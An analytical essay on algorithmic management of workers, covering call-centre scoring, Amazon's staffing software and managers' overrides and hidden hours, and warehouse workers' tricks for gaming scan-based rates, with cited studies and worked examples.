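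"Adherence" measures how closely an adviser keeps to the schedule. A BT adviser explained that starting a break at 10:01 instead of 10:00 lowers the score, even if a customer is still on the line. Suppose adherence is the share of an eight-hour shift in which the adviser is doing what the schedule shows. If a call runs four minutes into a break, the adviser is off schedule for those four minutes and, if they take the full break, for another four at the end. Three such calls add up to 24 minutes and lower the score to 95%. The adviser can limit the loss only by hurrying the customer or giving up part of the break.

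In Greece, bonuses depended partly on these statistics and partly on two evaluations a week by supervisors. Managers also compiled league tables. One worker said the tables made everyone perform for themselves and stopped them feeling like a team.

The interviewees often blamed managers more than software. Some supervisors overlooked a late break while others insisted on every minute, and supervisors at BT could change which figures they monitored. One BT worker had heard from someone senior in human resources that managers who wanted to get rid of someone could find grounds in the system. This weakens the argument that scores prevent favouritism, especially when each worker has many scores. If an adviser has 15 unrelated targets and a 95% chance of meeting each one in any month, the chance of missing at least one is 54%, so a hostile manager would have something to use against the adviser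 in more than half of all months.

The study recruited many of its interviewees at BT through union contacts, and a large proportion were union members, so they may be more critical than their colleagues. Not all of them objected to measurement itself, and one saw no other way to run a call centre. Fortune (2025) ranked Teleperformance 16th on its list of the best companies to work for in Europe, but the ranking covers the whole company, so conditions in particular teams could still be harsh.

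### When software scores every call

Software can now transcribe and score all of an adviser's calls, where supervisors used to judge a small sample. Pannini and Benassi surveyed more than 700 UK call centre workers in November 2025 for *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (2026). In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of advisers said their employer recorded their voice constantly. The recordings typically go through sentiment analysis software, which estimates the mood of a conversation from what people say or how they say it. According to Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026), Co-op Legal Services in Britain also uses OpenAI's technology to grade staff calls against more than 50 criteria. The company says the AI only supports its operations.

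Employers have a good argument for scoring everything. Suppose one in ten of an adviser's calls goes badly, and a supervisor listens to five calls a month, chosen at random. The supervisor will hear no bad calls in 59% of months, and two or more in 8%. One adviser can therefore look much worse than an equally good colleague in the same month. Scoring every call removes this luck, and also makes it easier to spot recurring problems and decide what training people need.

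Averaging scores over many calls does not remove errors that run in the same direction every time. If the software deducts three points a call for a regional accent, the average over 400 calls will be three points too low. A supervisor can be prejudiced too, but a worker may have a different supervisor next year. Union representatives at eight call centres told Pannini and Benassi that they feared such errors, particularly for people with strong accents and for neurodivergent staff. Managers and software suppliers generally replied that the tools analyse only the technical content of calls. Nobody in the study tested either claim, though some workers had seen their scores drop without explanation after the software arrived.

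According to the union representatives, these scores can change the variable part of an adviser's pay by up to 40%. Some call centres let advisers ask a manager to review a badly scored call, while in others this is difficult. Workers seemed less negative about the software where managers could correct it. But a review works only if the manager understands the score, and many managers had little idea how the software produced it.

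### Strain and injuries

*Digital Surveillance and Algorithmic Management in the Metal Industry* (Öngel, 2026) reports a survey of 665 metalworkers at 109 workplaces in Turkey. The United Metalworkers' Union ran it in March 2026 at workplaces where it was already organised. Workers chose whether to answer, and most of the survey's statements described harm, so the results probably lean towards criticism.

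Of the workers surveyed, 24% said they had a performance score, and 33% did not know whether they had one. Of the 158 with a score, 101 said it at least partly affected their pay, bonus or continued employment. Of all respondents, 34% said the pace and monitoring left them mentally exhausted by the end of the day, 33% said pressure for speed sometimes made them break safety rules, and 29% said constant monitoring put them under stress. Fewer than half agreed with each complaint, even though a union ran the survey.

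The pressure workers reported depended on the type of system tracking them and hardly at all on the number of systems. Pressure averaged 2.72 on a five-point scale among workers who received their orders and times on a tablet, compared with 2.43 among the rest. Cameras made a similar difference. Turnstiles and the screens attached to machines made no difference, although the screens also display output. Öngel suggests that pressure comes from devices that follow one person through the shift or assign that person's next task. Workers who listed performance scoring among the systems that tracked them reported only slightly more pressure, and the gap could be due to chance.

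In the survey, workers who said they knew exactly how the system reached its decisions reported much more pressure than those who did not. Perhaps understanding a system makes workers more aware of its demands, or perhaps workers under pressure try harder to find out how it works. Either way, the survey gives little reason to expect that explaining a score will by itself make it less stressful, though workers need an explanation to challenge a score.

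In *The association between core functions of algorithmic management and work-related health problems*, Müller, Danailova and colleagues (2026) analysed telephone interviews conducted in spring 2022 with 27,242 workers in 29 European countries. The survey asked whether employers used digital devices to monitor workers, allocate their tasks or shifts, and have other people rate their performance. It also asked about five health problems that work had caused or made worse: stress or depression, muscle and joint pain, headaches or eyestrain, fatigue, and accidents. Each additional function was associated with 6% to 11% higher odds of each problem. Monitoring was the only function linked to all five.

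The increase is small, since 11% higher odds turn a 36% risk of headaches or eyestrain into about 38%. Each additional ordinary stressor, such as time pressure or bullying, raised the odds of the health problems by 44% to 85%. The comparison may understate the harm because the researchers held time pressure and lack of autonomy constant, and monitoring may damage health by increasing them. But a single survey cannot show what caused what, and employers may monitor more closely in jobs that were already unhealthy. The link with accidents was clear in only two countries, Greece and Sweden.

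Injuries at Amazon are more sharply disputed. In 2023 its warehouses recorded 6.54 injuries per 100 full-time workers, compared with 4.8 for all US warehouses and 5.4 for those with at least 1,000 staff. Amazon considers the second comparison the fair one, because the buildings it includes average 1,400 employees. It also points out that its injury rate fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023 while deliveries got faster. It attributes the faster deliveries to keeping goods closer to customers, not to pushing people harder. If so, faster delivery did not require faster picking, and the falling injury rate does not show whether faster picking is dangerous.

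Amazon's own staff studied injury risk in 2020 in an internal project called Soteria. Early in the pandemic, the company had temporarily stopped disciplining people for slow work and given workers more time off. ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns* reports that the project team found both policies lowered the risk of injury and asked to make them permanent. Company leaders refused because of the possible effect on productivity. Amazon says its economists later found the study flawed. It also says that a Washington state judge ruled, after six weeks of testimony, that the state's labour department had not established that the pace of work was hazardous, and that the ruling was upheld on appeal.

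Amazon's injury rate fell from 9.01 in 2019 to 6.59 in 2020, the year of the pause, and then rose to 7.64 in 2021. This fits the Soteria findings, but in 2020 Amazon also had mass absences, mass hiring and a period of unlimited unpaid leave, any of which could have changed the rate. Managers kept disciplining people during the pause. Because they couldn't issue warnings for slow work, they issued more for behaviour, attendance and safety.

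Employers often justify tracking on safety grounds, and some software does make work safer. Amazon says its algorithms now direct staff to shelves between mid-thigh and shoulder height, cutting the cumulative forces on the lower back by an average of 5% and on the shoulder by 7%. The software does this by choosing where goods go, which does not require scoring each worker's speed. In the Turkish survey, 54% of metalworkers rejected the claim that digital monitoring prevents accidents, and 26% accepted it.

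### Whether tracking raises output

Amazon's leaders evidently believed that the threat of discipline keeps output up, since they gave productivity as their reason for refusing to end it. The evidence for that belief is weaker than their confidence suggests. According to the software junior managers use for their checks, workers who play the speed games on their screens become 20% more productive over time than those who do not. Amazon says the games are voluntary and not meant to make people work faster. If they are voluntary, quick and competitive workers may be more likely to play, which alone could explain much of the gap.

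The pause in discipline coincided with too many other changes to be a useful test. The New York Times reported that JFK8, Amazon's warehouse on Staten Island, was among the company's top performers in late May 2020, when it brought in 1.68 million items in a week. That suggests a warehouse can perform well without dismissing people for slowness. But demand was exceptionally high, and Amazon had not announced the pause clearly at JFK8, so some workers still thought they could lose their jobs over a low rate.

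Employers also want more than speed. Before the pandemic, Amazon lost about 3% of its hourly workers each week, or roughly 150% a year, almost double the rate in retail and logistics. Tracking may not be the main cause, but several former executives who helped design the company's systems thought turnover and pressure over productivity had become too serious to ignore. An employer has to recruit and train a replacement for every worker who leaves, and a measure of each worker's hourly output does not include that cost.

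In call centres the score can rise while the service gets worse. One BT worker said that advisers hurried because they knew a call was taking too long, instead of doing what the customer needed. If the customer has to ring back, two short calls score better on handling time than one long call that solves the problem. In an interview published by McMaster University's DeGroote School of Business, a researcher cited survey evidence that customers get better service where staff can use their experience and do not fear punishment. This is a correlation, and well-run call centres may treat both staff and customers well. It does suggest that employers who want to know whether tracking works should count problems solved as well as calls finished.

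## Why floor managers and workers ignore the system's recommendations

Unlike a performance score, which affects a worker whether or not anyone agrees with it, a recommendation has no effect until someone acts on it, and floor managers and workers often do not. Some openly override the system by entering a different shift or sending a worker to a different station. Others leave the recommendation on the screen and carry on. They do this for several reasons, some of them good, though head office tends to regard both responses as obstruction.

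### Four reasons for the same decision

Suppose software recommends that a packing supervisor send two of ten packers to the loading dock, but the supervisor keeps all ten.

One possible reason is that the recommendation looks wrong. A supervisor may stop believing the software if, for example, it recommended the same move an hour earlier and reversed it 20 minutes later. The psychologists Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this reaction "algorithm aversion" in 2015, after finding that people abandon algorithms once they have seen them make mistakes, even when they would do better to keep using them. In 2018 they found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output, even slightly.

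A supervisor may ignore a recommendation to move two of ten packers to the loading dock because they have information that is missing from the system, such as a truckload of bulky orders due at half past two. Head office may also judge the supervisor on the packing area's output, which gives them little reason to shorten a queue at the loading dock. Following the recommendation also takes effort, because the supervisor has to pick two people, explain the move and reorganise the remaining eight.

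Each reason calls for a different remedy, so it matters which one applies. Records of what people did, and experiments that change one thing at a time, are better evidence than the supervisor's own explanation. That explanation will not settle the question, because someone who is protecting the packing area's figures can sincerely believe that the area needs ten people.

| Reason for disregard | What the records should show | What should reduce it |
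|---|---|---|
| The output looks wrong | Overrides increase after visible errors, and do no better than the recommendations they replace | Removing odd outputs, or letting people make small changes |
| The person knows something the system does not | Overrides cluster in particular situations and do better than the recommendations | Entering the missing fact into the system |
| The person is rewarded for a different result | Overrides lean one way, such as towards more staff, and help the person's own area more than the site | Changing the reward |
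| Following it costs effort | Disregard increases with distance, difficulty and workload | Making the recommendation easier to carry out |

Several reasons can apply at once. When a supervisor believes a recommendation is wrong, it is especially hard to tell whether the belief is correct, because it feels the same to the supervisor either way. Checking would require knowing whether the override turned out better than the recommendation would have, and nobody can observe the result of a recommendation that wasn't followed.

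### Amazon's AutoFlow

Amazon has been trying to get warehouse managers to follow staffing software for more than a decade. Managers once used Excel and their own judgement to decide how many people each station needed. In about 2014, according to a 2021 Bloomberg Businessweek article, the company flew its warehouses' spreadsheet experts to Seattle, where software engineers turned their methods into a program called AutoFlow. Early versions recommended putting half an employee at one station and half at another.

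In the spring of 2019, executives instructed managers at BFI4, Amazon's flagship warehouse near Seattle, to rely on AutoFlow's recommendations, which changed every 15 minutes. Managers could override the program if they saw something go wrong, but mostly they had to leave it alone. Evan Shobe, who then ran the shipping department, remembered the message as "let the train run into the wall" and learn from it. He found this hard to accept because he thought the shipping team would have done better than the software.

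At first the program overreacted to modest changes in demand. It sent workers to new stations and ordered them back a couple of hours later, which wasted time. It improved, and Amazon moved troubleshooting from each warehouse to an office in Arizona, where staff could monitor several sites at once.

Amazon could reasonably conclude from this that managers should put up with a bad period while the software improves, although AutoFlow might have improved as fast, or faster, without the instruction. The BFI4 account has no comparison with a similar warehouse where managers could still override the software and engineers studied their reasons. Frontline workers also bore part of the burden, since they had to walk back and forth.

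### Moving people every three minutes

In June and July 2026, Business Insider published two reports on the successors to AutoFlow. Both drew on internal documents, and the second also drew on managers' Slack messages. *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a summary of the July report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes three systems. DOPLERS calculates how many people to put where. Full Facility Load Balancing recommends moving workers between areas during the shift. Right Link Station automatically records when support staff sign in.

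In *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time*, Drecksler (2026) reports that Full Facility Load Balancing recalculates about every three minutes and flags workers to move from overstaffed areas to busier ones. The pilot concentrates on Container Build, where workers load packages into outbound carts. Amazon planned to extend the software within the year to every fulfilment centre in North America that uses robots.

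The planning documents estimated that the software could save nearly 7 million hours of labour and $193 million a year. That is about $28 an hour, so the estimate seems to count every hour the software frees as an hour of labour cost saved. At 2,000 hours per worker a year, the hours equal about 3,500 full-time jobs, or less than half a percent of Amazon's US workforce. The saving is real only if Amazon then pays for fewer hours or the workers do something useful where they move.

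When a program recalculates every few minutes, "too few packages" can easily be chance. Suppose packages reach an area at random, at an average of 20 a minute. A 15-minute count averages 300 and typically differs from that by about √300 ≈ 17, or 6%. A three-minute count averages 60 and typically differs by about √60 ≈ 8, or 13%. A program that reacted to each three-minute count would respond to swings more than twice as large, in percentage terms, even though the average rate was the same. Amazon's program need not have this fault, because a program can recalculate every three minutes and still average over a longer period.

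A mistaken recommendation to move a worker wastes more time when the walk is long. If the next area is four minutes away, sending someone there and back during a ten-minute lull takes eight of the ten minutes. Software that doesn't count the walk would still recommend the move, just as a scheduling program that counts only wages leaves out the journey to work.

### Overrides, "hidden hours" and enforcement

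Warehouse managers repeatedly ignored the recommendations. Some asked engineers to turn off the automatic staffing controls, and others wanted the head of each warehouse to be able to do so. Shortly after Amazon first tested limits that stopped managers from departing from the software's plan, one manager asked on Slack for them to be switched off immediately and promised to explain later. A few minutes later, a product manager agreed to turn them off temporarily.

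Managers complained that the software recommended cutting staff after a brief dip in packages, pulled people away from urgent work, and stopped managers from reassigning workers who had nothing to do. Workers could not receive new tasks while the systems synchronised. One manager reported that the automatic moves left packages circling the building instead of going through the first time. Another, quoted in Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026), asked whether the software understood that a 250-pound man of six foot three was "way better at chasing" than a 67-year-old woman under five feet tall.

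Some managers also wanted to keep more people in their own areas to protect output there. Amazon acknowledges in its documents that some warehouses overstaffed, exploited loopholes in the system and "hid" hours by manually editing time records. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* describes the loopholes as ways to add staff hours. For example, a supervisor could record a packer as doing a different job, so that the packer keeps working in the area but the software doesn't count them there.

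Amazon's planners concluded that good recommendations were not enough, because manual changes and old habits would undermine even the best model. The documents set "hard enforcement" as the goal for 2026 and called enforcement the company's "highest-leverage mechanism". Amazon planned to gradually tighten limits on how far managers could depart from the software's recommendations. One measure of success that year was fewer manual staffing changes by managers.

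Amazon told Business Insider that the report's premise was wrong, that it was testing the software at a small number of US sites, and that managers still made the final staffing decisions with the help of better information. It called the savings figures inaccurate and hypothetical because they came from models rather than measured productivity. It also said that the quotations about enforcement came from an early planning document, that the problems were neither widespread nor persistent, and that the Slack channel had only a few managers and was for collecting feedback on the pilot.

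The point about the Slack channel is fair. People post there when something goes wrong, so the messages show what kinds of failure occurred but not how often. Amazon's claim that managers decide fits the episode in which a manager got enforcement switched off within minutes, but it fits less well with the plan to limit overrides. The claim can be accurate for the pilot even if the finished system would limit overrides, and the managers were objecting partly to that plan.

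All four reasons for ignoring recommendations appear in this case. Recommendations to cut staff during a brief dip looked wrong and may have been, since AutoFlow had overreacted in the same way. The comparison of the tall man and the small woman is a claim to have information the system lacks. Keeping people back to protect an area's output suggests a difference in rewards. The effort of rearranging a team every few minutes probably contributed too, although the reported messages contain no direct complaint about it.

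Managers may hide hours because their rewards are misaligned, but also because Amazon planned to limit open overrides and count them as failures. Under those rules, even a manager who is right about the staffing has a reason to hide the hours. Without such rules, a manager who simply had better information could override openly and explain why, so hidden hours would point more clearly to misaligned rewards. To interpret the hidden hours, Amazon would need to know whether managers were already hiding them before it began discouraging overrides.

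### When overrides help

A study in *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores* (Kwon, 2024), written with Ananth Raman and Jorge Tamayo, examines how managers can raise a store's labour productivity by overriding an AI tool that forecasts demand and schedules staff. The tool is very similar to the software that store managers use at large chains. A separate chapter, written with Raman, suggests one way overrides could help. Irregular schedules may match staffing more closely to demand, but they can also make people late or absent more often. A manager who replaces an erratic schedule with a steadier one would then be correcting for lateness and absences that the tool leaves out.

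Gap's trial, in which managers overrode the software to make workers' shifts more consistent, supports the same explanation. But head office had asked for those overrides, so the trial cannot show what managers would achieve without that instruction.

Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) compared managers with an algorithm in a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, reported in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*. They randomly assigned analysts to receive lists of cases drawn up by either managers or an algorithm, and randomly gave some cases a suggested completion date. When the algorithm replaced the managers, the share of cases that analysts finished on time fell by 5 percentage points. Suggested dates raised it by about 4 points.

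Ferreira and Cermeño León link the managers' advantage to how they use discretion in matching analysts to cases. An agency's managers know which analysts are good at which cases. The Amazon manager was making a similar point in comparing two workers, and the experiment gives it some support. But an analyst may spend days on a case, while a warehouse worker may spend a few minutes at a station, and matching helps less when the jobs are simple and the manager has only moments to decide. The result also depends on the algorithm, since one with data on each analyst's past cases might have done as well as the managers.

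The suggested dates left the work and the decision with the analyst, and the gain from them was nearly as large as the loss from replacing the managers. An organisation can therefore sometimes get more from its software by treating the output as a suggestion, rather than always following it or ignoring it.

*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which uses records from a large retailer, finds that managers improved forecasts by selectively overriding the model when it had little historical data or when conditions were very uncertain. For a new product or a newly opened shop, for example, the model has few past examples to learn from, so a manager's experience of similar products or shops is more useful.

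### When overrides hurt

The same retailer's managers made forecasts worse when colleagues pressured them or when their incentives favored something other than accuracy. Amazon's planners suspect this pattern. A sales manager who wants plenty of stock has reason to raise a forecast, and a supervisor who will have to explain a backlog has reason to keep a spare worker.

*The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment by the Bauer Human-Centered AI Lab, studied shops where software recommends when to reorder goods and how much to buy. Managers put off ordering when the software recommended it and hurried to order when it did not. The paper attributes this to behavioural biases. But a manager with a full stockroom might have a good reason to wait, so the timing of the orders does not establish bias without evidence of how it affected stock and sales.

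Experienced people can also override algorithms badly. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who decide whether to release defendants on bail with the help of an algorithm that predicts risk. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most made overrides that were no better than random. Giving everyone discretion would therefore lower the average quality of decisions.

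Packing supervisors get faster feedback on staffing decisions than judges get on bail decisions. A judge may not learn for months whether a released defendant came back to court, and can never learn what a detained defendant would have done. A supervisor can see a queue forming in the packing area within minutes, but may never see the queue that two missing people caused at the loading dock. Quick feedback could therefore make a supervisor better at running the packing area without improving how they run the warehouse as a whole.

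### Packers who choose a bigger box

Workers disregard instructions too, as an experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba showed. An algorithm there prescribes which items to pack in which box and in what order, to waste as little space as possible. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that packers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, usually by switching to a larger box, which took longer and used more material.

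Sun and colleagues distinguish two causes of deviation. In "information deviations", the worker has information the algorithm lacks and finds a better solution. An item may be squashable, for example, or its recorded measurements may be wrong. In "complexity deviations", the worker finds the prescribed packing too awkward to carry out. A packer with a queue of orders may not want to work out how to fit eight objects exactly into a small box.

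The researchers addressed complexity deviations by changing the algorithm rather than forbidding larger boxes. They predicted which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. They randomly assigned orders to the old or new algorithm. For the targeted packages, the rate of switching to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

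An invented example shows why a recommendation that wastes space can be the better one. Suppose an order takes 40 seconds to pack in either of two boxes, and the larger box costs 5 cents more. A packer who tries the small box and gives up loses 30 seconds before starting again with the large one. At $18 an hour, those 30 seconds cost 15 cents. If *p* is the chance that the packer gives up, recommending the small box costs an expected 15*p* cents in lost time and saves an expected 5(1 − *p*) cents in cardboard, because there is no saving when the packer ends up using the large box. The large box is the better recommendation when

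$$15p > 5(1-p), \quad \text{that is, when } p > 0.25$$

If every packer followed instructions perfectly, *p* would be 0 and the small box would always be the best choice. The best recommendation therefore depends on how packers respond to it, and an algorithm that leaves this out is optimised for perfect compliance, which real warehouses don't have.

The improvement was modest. Workers still switched boxes for almost a quarter of the targeted packages, and the 4.5% saving applies only to those packages, so the saving across the warehouse was smaller. The experiment also measured packing, where one person carries out one instruction, whereas moving two people between areas affects everyone in both. Still, the trial is good evidence that a company can get workers to ignore fewer recommendations by changing what it recommends, without a new rule for workers.

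### Experience and the grocery shopper

INFORMS's *AI Helps Workers Most When Paired With Experience, New Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in about 160 US grocery stores with nearly 6,000 gig workers who pick groceries for the delivery company Instacart. Some of them received AI recommendations on how to move around the store and where to find each product.

Shoppers who got the recommendations picked 3.29% faster than those who did not, which would save about two minutes on an hour's picking. They were also 3.16% more productive and had a refund rate 3.83% lower. The largest effect was on shopping in more than one store, which rose by 32.5%. That makes sense if the guidance is most useful to shoppers who do not yet know where a store keeps its products.

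Less experienced shoppers relied more on the recommendations but did not consistently do better as a result. More experienced shoppers were better at combining the recommendations with their own judgement, especially on complicated orders and at busy times. A company that measured success by how often shoppers followed the recommendations would therefore have ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

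The researchers randomly assigned the guidance, so it very probably caused the overall gains. They could not randomly assign experience, and people who stay in the job for a long time may have been more skilful from the start, so training newcomers might not make them as good at using the tool. One of the researchers works for Maplebear, the company behind Instacart, which has a commercial interest in the result.

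In Grudin's terms, Instacart's tool, unlike Amazon's, benefits the person who does the work of using it. It saves shoppers effort, and a shopper who finds the lentils sooner can finish the order sooner and take another. When an Amazon warehouse supervisor gives up two workers, the supervisor's own area has more to do with fewer people, while the loading dock and head office benefit.

Workers can accept even software that assigns their tasks. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2019 experiment on 50 pickers in an Alibaba warehouse, in which assigning work by algorithm greatly increased productivity without alienating the workers. Each picker collected the items on a list of about 20, then got another list. They were paid by the hour, so their only reason to prefer one list to another was that some were harder. The sample was small and came from one warehouse, but the result counts against the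 idea that workers resist algorithms simply because they are algorithms.

### Whether accuracy can be measured without enforcement

An Amazon planning document argued that the company could not truly measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcement. The difficulty is real, because when a supervisor keeps ten packers instead of the recommended eight, Amazon cannot observe how the shift would have gone with eight.

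Comparing the recommendations that managers followed with the ones they overrode does not show whether overriding helps, because managers may override mostly when something has gone wrong, such as a jammed conveyor. Suppose a warehouse handles 100 packages per hour of labour when managers follow the software and 90 when they override it. If following the software during those problems would have produced only 80, overriding raised output by 10, even though the comparison suggests that it lowered output by 10.

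Amazon's argument also has a weakness, because permanently banning overrides would only change which result is missing. If Amazon enforced every recommendation, it could see how a shift went with the recommended eight packers, but not how it would have gone with the manager's ten. It could report how its plan performs, but it could not find out whether managers would have done better.

Random assignment supplies both results. Suppose managers ask to override 1,000 recommendations, and Amazon allows 800 and blocks 200 chosen by lottery, so the two groups should contain about the same share of jams. If the 800 average 90 packages per labour hour and the 200 average 80, the overrides were worth about 10 packages an hour. If individual results typically vary by 20 packages, the margin of error on that difference is about 3, so 200 blocked overrides would be more than enough to detect it.

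Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues have already run a similar field experiment with a company's prices. Across 32,000 products in 12 countries, they blocked some of the price changes that staff proposed in place of the algorithm's prices. To limit the business risk, they included only changes they expected to do worse than others. This caution was sensible, but it means that the result applies to the least promising overrides and cannot show how well staff's best ideas would do. A trial at Amazon would have the same limit if it left out the overrides that managers felt most strongly about.

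Peru's environmental agency went further by comparing managers' whole lists of cases with the algorithm's. The share of cases finished on time was 5 points higher with the managers' lists. If the agency had simply enforced the algorithm's lists, it would have seen the share finished on time but would not have known that its managers could do better.

A lottery over single overrides would not work well for staffing. Blocking one move changes the queues in two areas, and the software uses those queues to calculate new recommendations three minutes later, so the blocked and unblocked decisions would affect each other. The planners also reasonably argue that a manager who accepts three moves out of five has not tested the software's plan, which may only work as a whole. It would be better to assign entire shifts at random, with managers required to follow the software on some and free to override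 it on others. Amazon would compare packages handled per paid hour across the whole building, along with late departures and injuries. The trial would take longer because there are fewer shifts than overrides, and managers would need a way to stop a move that put somebody in danger.

Amazon can check some of the software's accuracy without a trial. Full Facility Load Balancing relies on forecasts of how many packages will arrive, and Amazon can compare each forecast with the number that came, whether or not anyone followed the staffing advice. The comparison is less exact for areas late in the process, such as Container Build, because the number of packages reaching them depends on how well other areas are staffed. But it could directly test managers' complaint that the software overreacts to brief dips. The complaint is correct if package numbers usually recover within ten minutes of a recommendation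 to cut staff.

Hidden hours threaten the measurement more than overrides do. An open override leaves a record of what the software recommended, what the manager did and when. An edited time record makes it look as if eight people did the work of ten, so the software's plan appears to succeed and the next shift may be planned for only eight. Managers have more reason to edit records when they are forced to follow a plan but still blamed for its results. On the shifts where Amazon required managers to follow the software, it could trust the hours they reported only if it exempted them from blame for the backlog.

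## How the data fed to these systems gets distorted

Scheduling and tracking software relies on records such as scans, clock-ins, availability forms and a shop's requests for staff hours. These records can be wrong, as when some Amazon managers edited time records to hide hours. The cause may be an honest mistake, a change someone made to protect themselves, or an attempt to game the system.

Honest errors are unintentional, as when a scanner logs its user out in the middle of a task or a student's availability form still shows last term's classes. In a defensive adjustment, someone changes a record, or the way they work, so that the system registers work they did. For example, a warehouse trainer might enter a code to show that they spent an hour without scans on teaching. Gaming is deliberate distortion meant to get a better score, schedule or staffing level, such as clocking in from home.

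Different causes of distortion can look identical in the data. An edit that adds 30 minutes of "training" to a time record may correct an omission or hide a long break, and often only someone who was there can tell whether it made the record more accurate. The cause matters because the remedies differ. Faulty scanners need repair, and missing work needs a category in the software, but gaming may call for a change in how managers use the record.

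Some cases are hard to classify. If an availability form accepts only yes or no, a worker who would cover a Saturday night in an emergency, but not every week, has to choose between a false "no" and the risk of working every Saturday. The "no" may still describe what the worker wants better than a "yes" would.

Researchers have begun to study wrong inputs to scheduling software. *The Real Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Work Schedules*, a study of Los Angeles, cites a 2025 working paper by Kwon, Moreno and Raman, *The impact of input inaccuracy on leveraging AI tools*, which takes its evidence from algorithmic labour scheduling. The working paper is about inaccuracy, which may be accidental. To show that shops or their staff entered wrong data on purpose, a study would need further evidence, such as errors that are mostly in one direction. If 50 of 100 wrong availability forms show too many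 free hours and 50 too few, carelessness is the likely cause. If 90 wrongly rule out Saturday nights, workers are probably trying to keep those nights free.

### Work that the scanners miss

*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) is a two-year study of how Amazon warehouse workers deal with tracking. From September 2020, Cheon followed three online communities run by the workers, spending at least 20 hours a week on them during two periods of closer observation. Cheon also interviewed 16 members, each from a different warehouse, across 12 US states. None of them was a manager, and Cheon did not observe work inside a warehouse, so the study describes the system as workers understand it. People who join forums about their job may also know more tricks than their colleagues.

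The interviewees distinguished "direct" from "indirect" work. Receiving, stowing, picking and packing are direct because they produce a stream of scans that the software turns into a rate. Restocking stations, fetching empty containers and training new staff are indirect and produce few or no scans. One worker who trained others said the computer showed her as doing nothing, so she entered a code to account for the time. Managers enter other indirect work by hand, but workers did not always know this. One found out only by asking a manager why nobody had scanned her badge.

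The data on direct work also contains errors. Scanners log people out without warning, and a picker may not notice until after the next item. One worker reported that someone who clocked out a minute late could lose a full hour on the record. Another objected that the rate did not account for large, awkward items or problems that took a long time to sort out.

To correct an error, the worker has to convince a manager, and the outcome can depend on how well they get on. The system once recorded an interviewee as being on a break for an hour when she was working. Her manager accepted her explanation, but she credited their good relationship and thought other people would have had trouble. Cheon and Erickson found that workers saw managers as the unpredictable part of the system.

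Managers who correct the tracking data can introduce new errors. Suppose a fault records 20 minutes of false idle time for each of two packers, and the manager clears it only for the one they like. Anyone at head office who compares the two records will see a difference in effort that comes entirely from the manager's preference.

### Tricks

Workers in the study used the word "tricks" for ways to raise their recorded rate or get a little more rest. Because the software mostly measures scans and the time between them, most tricks change one or the other.

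| Trick | How it works | Effect on the work itself |
|---|---|---|
| Cherry-picking | A picker with a spread-out route logs out for five minutes, until the software offers the route to someone else | A colleague gets the slow route, and the orders wait |
| Virtual picking | A picker prints the barcodes for items and shelves and scans them all in one place | Saves walking, but the scans no longer show where the picker was |
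| Repeat scanning | A stower with ten identical books scans one book and the shelf ten times, then shelves all ten together | Saves movements, but a miscount makes the stock record wrong |
| Pick and choose | A picker starts with quick items, such as chocolate bars, to leave time for bulky ones | The same work in a different order |
| Menu screen | A picker opens a menu on the workstation, which stops the clock between scans | A bathroom break without a penalty |
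| A friend's scan | A neighbour stows one item at an absent worker's station | A short interruption for the neighbour |
| False location | A worker uses a fake GPS app to clock in by phone | The company pays for time when the worker was not there |

Workers use tricks to get rest partly because the performance measure doesn't account for ordinary needs. Someone who opens a menu screen before going to the bathroom distorts the data by hiding an absence, but they would have no reason to do this if the system allowed for bathroom breaks. Tricks such as cherry-picking are harder to defend because they make a colleague worse off.

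### Work games

Cheon and Erickson explain the tricks with an idea from the sociologist Michael Burawoy, whose 1979 book *Manufacturing Consent* described working in a factory that paid a bonus for beating a quota. The machine operators called beating the quota "making out". They improvised tools and sped up their machines to do it, and Burawoy became absorbed in it too. He thought people worked so hard because trying to beat the quota made a tedious job interesting, not because of coercion or the extra money. Their efforts also produced more for the company, and in trying to beat the quota, they accepted it as the rule of the game.

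Cheon and Erickson sort the warehouse workers' tricks by how far the workers accept the employer's rules. In "active consenting-resistance", workers accept the goal of a high rate and outwit the tracking to reach it, as in virtual picking. Most of the tricks are of this kind. In "passive consenting-resistance", they still do the job but break a rule unnoticed, such as by sitting on a case of bottled water to rest. In "non-consenting resistance", they refuse to go along with the system at all, and fake their location or hide in the restroom.

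On this account, much of what looks like resistance also serves the employer. The workers put their ingenuity into meeting Amazon's targets instead of challenging them, and the small wins make a hard job more bearable. Cheon and Erickson thought Amazon was unlikely to act on the tricks they published, because most of them help keep productivity high.

The argument that these tricks serve the employer is convincing for some and weak for others. Burawoy's colleagues had to make more parts to beat their quota, but Amazon's rate counts scans, which can go up without more work being done. Shelving ten books in one movement probably saves time. Cherry-picking only moves a slow route to somebody else, and faking a location gives Amazon nothing. Repeat scanning can harm Amazon, as one worker said its biggest problem was mismatches between its internal inventory and its online store. Whether a trick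 serves the employer depends on what happens to the goods, which the worker's score does not show.

### Goodhart's law and the AI-usage target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down once governments rely on them for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply the idea to any measure that becomes a target. A measure tracks a goal only as long as people behave in the usual way. Once it becomes a target, people are rewarded for anything that raises it, and the easiest way to raise it may do nothing for the goal. For example, scans per hour are a good measure of picking as long as workers scan items only when they pick them.

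The easier a measure is to raise without doing the work, the more distorted it gets. Faking a warehouse pick takes some planning, but asking a chatbot a pointless question takes a few seconds. In 2026 such faking became a problem in offices, where employers had begun to measure how much their staff used AI.

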